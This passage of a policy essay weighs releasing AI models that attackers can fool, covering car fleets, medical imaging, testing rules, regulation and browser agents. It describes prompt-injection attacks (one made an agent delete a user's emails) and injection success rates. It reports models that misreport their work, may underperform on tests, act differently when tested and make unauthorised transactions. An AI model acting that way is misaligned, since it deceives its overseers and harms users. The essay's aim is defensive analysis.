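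### When every car has the same weakness

Airbags are a useful precedent for early release. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had caused 320 deaths in the United States by the start of 2009 and saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Manufacturers improved the design as the deaths revealed its faults. Those deaths happened in separate crashes, though, and no attacker could make every airbag in the country fail at once, as one might with copies of an easily fooled model.

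A shared weakness in a driverless fleet could cause a common-cause failure. In this invented example, a fleet prevents 800 deaths a year, but one weakness in its software would let an attacker kill 20,000 people. If the chance of that attack in any year is $p$, the expected number of lives saved is

$$800 - 20{,}000p$$

The gain vanishes when $p$ reaches 4%, or one attack every 25 years on average. The crash record would give the developer almost no warning that $p$ was too high:

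| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected lives saved a year | Chance of no attack in the first five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 95% |
| 4% | 0 | 82% |
| 10% | −1,200 | 59% |

In all three cases, the most likely record after five years is 4,000 lives saved and no attack. Even at a 10% yearly chance of an attack, where the fleet does far more harm than good on average, the developer would probably have an excellent safety record to show the regulator. Ruling out a yearly chance of 4% with 95% confidence would take 74 years without an attack, and that assumes the chance stays the same, which it won't if attackers get better.

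Driving more miles gives a developer plenty of evidence about ordinary faults, because each trip is another chance for one to appear, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is. Cars that all run the same software share the same weakness, and a billion trips on which nobody exploits it don't show when somebody will. The developer has to estimate the chance of an attack from what skilled attackers can do when it hires them, and from who might want to attack. Thieves wouldn't profit from killing large numbers of people, so the attackers to consider are mainly terrorists and hostile governments. Their past behaviour is a poor guide because they have never had the chance to attack this technology.

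The break-even chance depends heavily on how many people one attack can kill. An altered sign at a single junction might kill a few people before someone notices it. If it killed 20, it would take 40 attacks a year to cancel the 800 lives saved. Altered signs are unlikely to outweigh the benefits of a fleet this safe, although the developer still has obligations to the pedestrians at those junctions. An attack that spreads through software is more dangerous, even if it is much less likely.

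In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix a shared problem with how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. No attacker was involved, and federal data showed no incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. During an attack, a developer might have only minutes to pause the affected service.

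If the developer of the hypothetical fleet could halt its cars quickly enough to limit the deaths to 5,000, the break-even chance of an attack would rise from 4% to 16%. Running half the cars on a second model with a different weakness would limit the deaths from one attack to 10,000, although the expected number of deaths would stay the same if each model had the same yearly chance of attack as the original. A city would have fewer injured people to treat at once, and half the fleet would stay in service.

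If a backlash led regulators to ban the fleet for ten years after the attack, another 8,000 people would die whom the cars would have saved. That would bring the attack's death toll to 28,000 and lower the break-even chance to 2.9% a year. Kalra's worry about public reaction therefore matters even more for attacks than for ordinary crashes.

### Why someone would fool a medical model

In a 2019 *Science* article summarised in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues argued that in medicine, the attacker may be the person who submits the image. They thought the American health system gave people both the motive and the opportunity to attack diagnostic models. In their hypothetical example from eye care, official guidelines require insurers to cover a procedure when a patient meets certain criteria. Someone who wanted the payment could alter an image so that a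 model classified the patient as meeting them.

A lot of money depends on such decisions. *Rebirth of Distributed AI* describes an argument that American insurers will rely on machine learning to decide claims worth billions of dollars. *From expansion to intelligent governance* reports an American anti-fraud association's estimate that fraud takes 3% to 10% of health spending each year. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning* identifies insurance fraud as a motive for altering a healthy person's lung scan so that a model finds COVID-19.

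The fraud estimate shows that many people are willing to cheat insurers and already do so without fooling a model. A dishonest clinic, for example, can exaggerate a diagnosis on a form. A weakness in a diagnostic model adds to losses from fraud mainly when an insurer uses the model to catch such exaggerations, or trusts it enough to stop paying people to check claims.

A clinic is also easier to deter than a stranger who alters a road sign, because its name is on every claim. Suppose a clinic alters 1,000 scans a year, half of them fool the model, and each success brings in $800, for a total of $400,000. If audits give it a 10% chance of being caught and the penalty is $5 million, its expected penalty is $500,000, which is more than it gains. An insurer might therefore prevent more fraud by auditing a few hundred claims than by trying to make the model robust.

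For someone with a motive, a medical model may be easier to fool than a self-driving car's. Finlayson and colleagues note that medical images are highly standardised, so an attack doesn't have to survive changes in light or viewing angle as it does on the road. Many medical models also share a basic structure, so an attack on one is more likely to work on others. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, a paper on models that read heart traces, notes that a single alteration can sometimes fool a network whatever sample it is added to. A fraudster who had such an alteration could use it on every patient's trace.

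The insurer loses money, but the patient can be hurt too. A false diagnosis may lead to treatment she doesn't need, and it may stay in her records and mislead the next doctor. She probably doesn't know about the fraud, and she can't protect herself by reading the model's warnings.

Finlayson and colleagues also discussed whether to act before such attacks appear or wait until the threat is clearer. Acting early may mean paying for defences that soon become obsolete and delaying useful tools, while waiting may leave hospitals dependent on models that are hard to replace. They suggested a modest step, which was to store a digital fingerprint of each image when the machine takes it so that an auditor could later detect a change. This seems worth doing early because it is cheap and doesn't delay the model's release. It wouldn't catch a clinic that submits a genuine image of a different patient,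 but insurers faced this kind of fraud before they used machine learning.

Medical language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A model that summarises patients' records reads letters and forms written by many people, and any of them could contain a hidden instruction. If the instruction made the model leave out an allergy, a doctor who read only the summary would not notice the omission. Telling her to check every summary against the original records would remove most of the time saved by using the model.

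### What the rules require

Since 2023, American law has required any company that wants to sell a medical device that contains software and can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release. The FDA also lets the maker of a machine-learning device submit a plan describing which changes it expects to make to the model and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts this plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

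Such plans suit routine improvements better than repairs after an attack. Retraining a model to resist altered scans may make it read some ordinary scans worse, so the new version needs testing on both. A plan written before anyone knew of the attack also may not cover the repair. The developer may then have to wait for another review while doctors keep using the vulnerable version or do without the model.

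In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and attacks that corrupt a model's training data. The article doesn't require a model that nobody can fool, which no developer could supply. It also doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so its effect depends largely on what regulators accept as "appropriate".

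The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. In the Act as passed in 2024, the second group includes many medical devices. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, but future rules under those laws must take the Act's requirements into account. Article 15 is therefore not a checklist for carmakers, and it doesn't yet give pedestrians protection they can rely on.

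### Who can catch the mistake

A doctor has a better chance than a passenger of catching a fooled model's mistake. She can look at the scan again, order another test or ask a colleague, and a slightly altered image will usually look the same to her as the original. But Finlayson and colleagues note that these models are most useful in borderline cases, where experts disagree. If the model classifies a doubtful scan as positive, the doctor may accept the result without suspecting an attack. A hospital that wants her as a safeguard should have her record her own reading before she sees the model's output.

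In a driverless taxi, there may be only seconds to react and nobody is at the wheel. The developer can put a human driver in the car during trials, but a person with nothing to do for hours may not react in time. The safeguard has to be in the car or on the road and work without the pedestrian's help.

The harm from waiting also differs between the two fields. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers as the records suggest, keeping them off the road leads to injuries they would have prevented. This argument doesn't apply to a developer with no such record. In medicine, the harm depends on who would read the scan without the model. Suppose a hospital's doctors find 90 of every 100 cases of an eye disease, and a model raises this to 92. Waiting a year for better protection against attacks would mean missing two more cases in every hundred. In a district with no eye doctor, the same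 model might find 60 cases that nobody would otherwise find until the patients' sight was failing. Even if attackers spoiled one reading in twenty, it would find 57. Attackers would also have little reason to interfere if the screening was free and no payment depended on the result.

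## How much testing should come before release

Delaying the release of an easily fooled model protects people only if somebody uses the time to find and fix its weaknesses. The developer also has to decide when to stop testing, because nobody can finish testing a model that will attempt almost any task.

### Why testing has no natural end

Testers of a model that only reads road signs can list the signs, weather and distances it will encounter, so they at least know which failures to look for. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose language model, because people use it for legal work, medical questions and programming, and every tool they connect to it gives attackers another target. Even short prompts are too numerous to test exhaustively, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ different strings of 20 words.

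Testers also run out of hard tests. AISI took five months to build and secure a simulated company network, its hardest cyberattack test so far. The Jakarta Post reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solved it in just over five hours without human help. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The test measured the model's abilities with its safeguards off, not how easily an attacker could fool it. Still, a developer could wait months for a test like this and learn only that it was too easy for the model.

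Some models also seem to recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind only add false reassurance. The blogger also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than it could on some biology tests, but the main evidence is that its scores were uneven.

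### A rule for when to stop

A developer can still work out when another month of testing isn't worth the wait. Let $q$ be the chance that the month's testing prevents a loss, $L$ the size of that loss, and $C$ the cost of a month's delay. The developer should keep testing while

$$q \times L > C$$

Suppose a month of testing delays release at a cost of $5 million and has a 20% chance of preventing a $40 million loss. The expected saving is $8 million, so the developer should run the tests. At this cost, testing is worthwhile as long as the chance of preventing the loss is above 12.5%.

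That chance falls each time the testers find nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has one serious flaw, and a month of testing finds the flaw 40% of the time if it exists. Together these give the 20% above. After a clean month, the flaw is less likely to exist, so another month is less likely to find it:

| | Chance that the flaw exists | Chance that the next month finds it | Value of the next month |
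|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50% | 20% | $8.0 million |
| After one clean month | 37.5% | 15% | $6.0 million |
| After two clean months | 26.5% | 10.6% | $4.2 million |

The developer should stop testing after two clean months, because a third would cost $5 million and be worth only $4.2 million. But there is still a 26.5% chance that the model has the flaw, so releasing it carries an expected loss of about $10.6 million. The rule shows only when more of the same testing stops being worthwhile. If the benefits of release are worth less than $10.6 million, the developer should restrict the model, redesign it or drop it.

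Evaluating each month of testing separately can mislead a developer when a test takes long to prepare. Suppose testers need one month to build their tools and then have a 40% chance of finding the flaw in the next. The first month looks worthless by itself, but the two months together cost $10 million and are worth $16 million, so the developer should judge them as one test.

A test is worth nothing if its result can't change what the developer does. If a company won't move its announced launch date and has no time left for repairs, $q$ is zero however good the testers are.

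### What to count, and whose losses

The loss $L$ should include only the harm that would occur before the developer could fix the flaw after release. If a model runs on the developer's servers and the developer could repair it within days of the first attack, the $40 million loss might fall to $10 million. The first month of testing would then be worth $2 million, and the developer should release sooner. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies people have downloaded, so it should count the full loss and test longer.

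Developers can easily overstate the harm of delay. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Waiting customers could still use the older model, so each month of delay deprived them only of the improvement and the savings. The developer also loses sales during a delay, but if a rival makes those sales, much of the loss is not a loss to society.

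The developer can gain much less from testing than society does. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the $40 million, through refunds and lawsuits, the first month of testing saves it an average of $0.8 million and costs it up to $5 million. It would therefore skip a test worth $8 million to society as a whole. This is a good reason not to leave the amount of testing entirely to the developer.

Even when everyone's losses are counted, the rule doesn't account for who bears them. Under the rule, the developer should release after two clean months, because another month of testing would cost $5 million and prevent an expected loss of only $4.2 million. That seems reasonable if the same customers would bear both. But if the $5 million is a benefit to customers and the $4.2 million would be lost by strangers who gain nothing from the model, a favourable total is not enough to justify release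 under Hansson's standard of a fair exchange of risks.

One remedy is to give strangers' losses more weight. If strangers bear the whole loss and the developer counts it double, the rule requires four clean months instead of two, but no one can prove that double is the right weight. A simpler remedy is to require some tests regardless of the delay, such as trying every publicly known attack before the model can affect people who never chose it.

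The developer also has to guess the 50% and the 40%, and the people guessing may be eager to release. It helps if they write their guesses down before testing starts, so that an outsider can ask why they put the chance of a serious flaw at 5% when testers found one in each of the last three models.

### Learning through release

OpenAI has long argued that a developer learns some things only by releasing a model. In a report on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) names "iterative deployment" as one basis of its safety framework. The term means releasing models in steps, watching how people use and misuse each one, and applying the lessons to the next. For example, OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes finding patterns of abuse and using them to improve a model's defences.

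The case for this approach is that real users and attackers do things no tester thought of. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that when the model came out in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that how a new model will behave once released is still uncertain. Frequent releases also make each change smaller, which gives banks, schools and security teams time to adapt.

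The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI considered too dangerous to release in full in 2019 because people might use it to generate misinformation. The company released it in stages, finishing that November. Techzine, a technology news site, now finds it laughable that anyone thought GPT-2 was more than a toy. This is a little unfair because a precaution against a 20% risk will look unnecessary four times out of five. But GPT-2 is a poor guide to releasing today's models. It could only write text, so even the worst unexpected harm was likely to be mild, whereas an agent with access to someone's email can do damage before anyone learns there is a problem.

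The main objection to learning through release is that the public bears the cost of the test. The developer pays a hired tester to find a flaw, but when a thief finds it, a victim who never agreed to take part loses money. In the example above, a month's delay costs $5 million, while learning about the flaw from attackers costs their victims $40 million.

Learning through release also works only if the developer finds out about the harm, which often goes unreported. Even if the developer does find out, van de Poel's condition still applies, and the developer should run every reasonable test before release.

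### How developers have behaved

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models. The same year, Google published the system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and xAI did the same with Grok 4.

Neither practice proves that the testing was bad. Automated tests may find in days what once took people months, and a developer can finish its tests on time but write them up late. But when a card is late, customers have to decide whether to trust a model with their accounts before they can read the results, and outside researchers can't check the developer's work.

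OpenAI has since published its system cards more promptly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated the day the rollout began, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also came out on release day. Customers can then read the results before they rely on the model, but outsiders see them too late to object to the release.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it weakened the promise, so that it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The decision now depends partly on the size of that lead, which safety tests can't measure.

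In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and for how it told users about its work (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that keeps strictly to its permissions may give up too easily at obstacles.

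OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped without anyone having to fool it. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety reasons, but not that it would do so because a model is easy to fool. When AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI had reported and released the model.

### What followed with GPT-6.2 Astra

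OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Outside testers had about three weeks with the new model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access on 26 October, sent its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

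Those first four days of testing were useful. In one test, SecureBio asks a model to help evade companies' checks on DNA orders. With its biology filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have got this help even without the repair. The repair restored a second line of defence for when someone gets past the filters. SecureBio's finding also shows a limit of learning through release, because years of experience with earlier models would have suggested that this defence was sound.

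OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra was worse at resisting jailbreaks, and the company adjusted what the model refuses. The system card, as thezvi quotes it, also reports that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The fault may be milder in the new model, but Jain's statement gave no figure for the standard GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or a lower one.

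The day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

### The thresholds developers set

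The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for two other categories, and OpenAI released it with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet.

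A developer whose model crosses a threshold can therefore still release it, but must add safeguards and judge whether they are good enough. How easily an attacker can fool the model matters only in that judgement, and the word "sufficiently" leaves unclear whether safeguards that an expert can break in six hours would pass.

Developers don't agree on the thresholds either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the policies that its member companies had published by February. Amazon's threshold covers models that help a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit valuable new flaws, while one of Meta's covers a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network by itself. Several policies require the help to be "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum concedes that each developer has to judge what counts. It also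 lists as unresolved how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

The Forum also found that the policies focus on unskilled attackers and generally don't cover skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. A release board that follows such a policy exactly could overlook these groups.

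### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, and to reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it promise to send regulators a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, and to go ahead only if they find those risks acceptable under criteria they propose themselves.

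California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable), they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and any part outside testers played in it. A large developer that published this report weeks late, as Google and xAI did with their model cards in 2025, would now risk a fine. But the law sets no minimum testing period or pass mark, and developers don't need the state's approval to release a model. New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from January 2027.

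OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how it meets the California law and the European code. It says some of its internal practices go further than the law requires.

American federal law leaves more to the developer. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days of access, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

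The scheme might not cover a browser assistant that any stranger can hijack, because the tests measure how well a model can attack others, not how easily others can fool it.

It is also hard to know how voluntary the scheme is. The government finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and it was still unpublished on 13 October. While the rules are secret, the public can't tell what a model had to pass. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system. A developer may well feel unable to refuse a request from a government that had recently restricted Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak.

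Congress may settle how much testing should come before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One of the proposals would require a licence before every release of an advanced model. The article also reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The accord that introduced such audits is voluntary, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

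### Who may stop a release

The law leaves most of the decision to release a model to the developer, so it matters who makes that decision inside the company. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

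This arrangement is weak because the leaders also answer for revenue and launch dates. A board could instead let the head of testing delay a release for a month without anyone else's agreement. Using the earlier figures, a needless delay costs $5 million and a justified one prevents a $40 million loss, so this power saves money overall if the head of testing is right more than one time in eight. Limiting each delay to a month would keep one very cautious person from blocking a model forever.

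Outside testers also need enough time to influence the decision. SecureBio's first findings led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra because they arrived more than two weeks before the launch. If they had first appeared in the final report, OpenAI would have had to repair and retest the model in four days or postpone the launch.

### What result stops it

Before testing starts, a board should write down which results would stop a release. People who have worked on a model for a year can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. For a browser assistant, the board might decide not to launch while testers can still make it send money to a stranger, or while more than one hidden command in 1,000 succeeds. These limits should depend on what the model can access and who would be hurt.

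The board also has to decide what to do when a test is missing. A configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and a developer under pressure can easily treat "not tested" as "no problem found". It is safer to treat a missing test of an important safeguard as a failed one, unless the company can switch off the feature that the safeguard protects. The same applies if the developer changes the model after the last test, because the public will get a version that no tester has attacked.

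### What a "preview" label excuses

Developers often release a model as a "preview", "beta" or "experimental" version. Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", before publishing the model's system card. Such a label gives users fair warning that the model may be slow, change without notice or make more mistakes than a finished product. It can also support users' consent if the developer explains what an attacker could do to them.

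Calling a release a preview doesn't make the model harder to fool, and attackers can use a preview as easily as a finished product. Lighter testing of a preview is justified only if the developer also limits the harm, for example by admitting a few hundred informed volunteers, blocking payments and setting an end date. If millions of people can connect a preview to their email, the developer should test it as thoroughly as any other release. California's law makes an exception for models a developer shares mainly for evaluation, but it would be hard to apply this to a product people use for everyday work.

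A label also does nothing for people who never see it, such as the clients whose messages an experimental assistant reads.

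## Limiting who can use the model and what it can do

A developer who can't stop attackers from fooling a model can still limit who uses it and what it can do. The developer can admit only vetted users, open the model to everyone behind filters, open it to everyone but give it few powers, or publish its weights (its parameters) for anyone to download.

| Form of release | Harm it prevents | Benefit it gives up | Whether the developer can undo it |
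|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | Misuse by people who would fail the vetting | Help for honest people without approval | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Public access with filters | Misuse by anyone who can't get past the filters | Harmless requests that the filters block | Yes, by tightening the filters or switching the model off |
| Public access with few powers | Large losses when somebody fools the model | Tasks that need the missing powers | Yes, by removing more powers |
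| Downloadable weights | Dependence on a few suppliers, but hardly any misuse | The ability to monitor, repair or withdraw the model | No |

Undoing a release only stops further harm. It doesn't return stolen money or make a leaked letter private again.

Developers can combine these options, and the right combination depends on the attack. Vetting users keeps out people who would jailbreak a model, but it doesn't protect a vetted user whose agent reads a stranger's hidden command. Filters are worth relying on only if they stop at least the common attacks, as the Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires. For browser agents, limiting what the agent can do matters most.

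### How often attackers fool browser agents

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes a trial of an agent that reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms in the user's own browser. The trial began in August 2025 with 1,000 paying subscribers. Anthropic attacked the agent with 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without the new safeguards. In one successful attack, the agent read a fake message from an employer with instructions to delete emails for security reasons, and it deleted the user's emails without asking first.

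New safeguards cut the rate to 11.2%. On a smaller set of four attack types that exist only in browsers, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode, where the agent asks for approval less often. In normal use, people had to approve purchases, publishing and the sharing of personal data. Anthropic also blocked the agent from financial sites and looked for volunteers whose setups were not safety-critical or sensitive.

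Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate", and it would be for an agent released worldwide with free access to millions of people's accounts. The same rate can be acceptable in a pilot with 1,000 volunteers and no access to banks, because those restrictions limit the damage. But like any small trial, the pilot could provide little evidence of how many thieves would attack later.

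Anthropic widened access to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to all paid plans in December. It declared the product generally available in August 2026 and published new test results in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. OpenAI published its own figures in September in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, except in the last row, which gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

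| Test | Older model or safeguards | Newer model or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot tests, 2025 | 23.6% without the new safeguards | 11.2% with them |
| Anthropic's harder test, 2026 | 16.7% for Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 0% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5 with current safeguards |
| OpenAI's automated attacks, 2026 | 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra |
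| Gray Swan's attacks, 2026 | 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra |

Each row uses different attacks, so the figures can't be used to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. The improvement within each row is large. Anthropic retired its original test because its attacks no longer succeeded against the company's newest models, even without extra safeguards. In the harder test, which uses attacks from professional red-teamers, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded without extra safeguards. The rate fell to zero after Anthropic added software that scans each page for hidden commands and a second check that compares each action with the user's request.

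The 16.7% figure is less comforting. It is how often these later attacks beat the best protection Anthropic had in November 2025, a month before it opened the agent to all paying customers. Nobody could have run that test at the time, because the attacks came from later work. Today's 0.3% could prove equally optimistic against attacks developed over the next year.

If the invented browser assistant encountered a hostile page in 100,000 sessions each month, a 0.3% attack success rate would still produce 300 victims. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly cautions that such percentages measure attacks in test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

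In its December 2025 statement on the Atlas browser, OpenAI said that prompt injection is unlikely to be fully solved and that its nature makes firm guarantees difficult. OpenAI advised users to give the agent narrow tasks, because a request to read all their emails and do whatever is needed leaves more room for a hidden command. This advice is sensible, but users who follow it give up some of the convenience for which they chose an agent.

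### Designing for a fooled model

The National Cyber Security Centre advises assuming that attackers will sometimes succeed. David C compares a language model to a deputy who acts with someone else's authority and can be confused by a stranger. In the worst case, an attacker can use any tool the model can use. A designer should therefore ask what an attacker could do with the model's access, and remove any access that would allow something intolerable.

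If the remaining risk is still unacceptable for the system, David C advises that the job may not suit a language model. A hospital might let a model summarise incoming letters but not change prescriptions, because a hidden command in one letter could poison a patient. The hospital could keep its existing conventional prescription software and lose only some convenience. It should also judge what risk is acceptable from the patient's position, since the patient would be the one harmed.

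David C recommends enforcing the limits with ordinary software outside the model. If payment software rejects anything above $50, a hidden command can make the model attempt a larger payment, but the payment won't go through. Telling the model never to spend more than $50 is a much weaker protection, because an attacker who fools the model may also get it to ignore that instruction.

A spending cap can prevent most of the loss without preventing a single attack. Suppose attackers succeed 20,000 times in a month:

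$$20{,}000 \times \$2{,}000 = \$40 \text{ million} \qquad\qquad 20{,}000 \times \$50 = \$1 \text{ million}$$

Capping each loss at $50 reduces total losses by 97.5%. To achieve the same reduction by making the model more robust, the developer would have to cut the success rate of attacks from 20% to 0.5%.

The cap may also drive thieves away. In the earlier example, an attacker kept a quarter of what he stole and spent $10 on each attempt. With a $50 cap, he keeps $12.50 from each success, so he needs to succeed 80% of the time to break even. If that deters thieves, the actual loss would be well below $1 million.

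The cap has to cover everything the agent spends for one user over a period. If it applies to each payment separately, an attacker can take $2,000 in forty payments. A cap prevents the agent from buying a $300 train ticket, so the user has to buy it herself or raise the limit for that purchase. The cap also doesn't stop an attacker from getting the agent to forward a tax return or send a resignation letter.

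Protecting private data requires a different limit. To steal a document through a hidden command, an attacker needs the agent to read the command, have access to the document and be able to send it out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the theft. Fortune (2025) reports that Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials. A hostile page can still mislead the agent about a hotel's price in that mode, but it can't make the agent open the user's inbox.

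Some tasks need both private data and strangers' text. An agent could handle them in two parts, with one copy of the model reading the hotel's page without any logins and another making the booking without seeing the page. The first copy should pass on only a price and a date, in a fixed format, because free text could contain the hidden command.

Email is harder, because an inbox contains both private messages and text from strangers. David C, repeating a principle from an online discussion, says that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't forward your email, so an agent that has just read a stranger's message shouldn't be able to either. Under this rule the agent can still summarise the inbox and draft replies, but the user has to send them.

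Developers can also limit how many times an attacker can try. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at first, even when they knew every component of the system, and suggested cutting off anyone who submits several suspicious inputs. This works best against attackers who type their inputs directly into the system. Someone who plants commands on web pages can try each version on a different user, so no single agent encounters more than one failed attempt. The developer would have to count failed attempts across all its users, which it can do only if it runs the service.

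### Approval by habit

Requiring an agent to ask the user before it pays or sends anything keeps a person in control without removing useful abilities. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. A written policy on when to ask for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3%, but that model's rate of leaking data stayed about the same.

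Those tests mostly measured mistakes the models made without being attacked. They still show that a model sometimes fails to ask for approval even after being told to, so the payment software should ask for it and show the real recipient and amount. If a fooled agent writes the approval request, it may describe a payment to a thief as a hotel deposit.

User approval is a weak safeguard when people approve requests without reading them, so asking less often can give better protection. Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 1,000 times a year, and five of those requests come from attacks. If she has learned to click "yes" and reads only one request in ten, she stops one attack every two years on average. If the agent asks only about payments above $50, perhaps 20 times a year, she might read nine requests out of ten. She would stop four or five attacks a year, provided all five involve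 such payments.

In its August 2026 release, Anthropic stopped requiring approval for every action. A second model now checks each action against the user's request and blocks any that don't match, although users can choose to approve actions themselves. The automatic check is as thorough on the thousandth action as on the first, but an attacker who finds a way past it could use that method on every customer, whereas inattentive users don't all make the same mistake at once. It seems best to use the automatic check for routine actions and ask a person to approve the few that are expensive or hard to reverse.

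Atlas also has a Watch Mode, which Fortune describes as keeping users aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites. But if the user has to watch every step, she has little reason to use the agent instead of doing the task herself.

User approval also affects who is to blame. A developer that knows people click through frequent approval requests can't treat each click as informed consent, just as it couldn't rely on a warning buried in the terms of service.

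### Separate access to dangerous abilities

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 but limited its most advanced cyber functions to vetted users. The company had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue.

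Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders. One level, Blue, is meant for most of them and covers work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to attacks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

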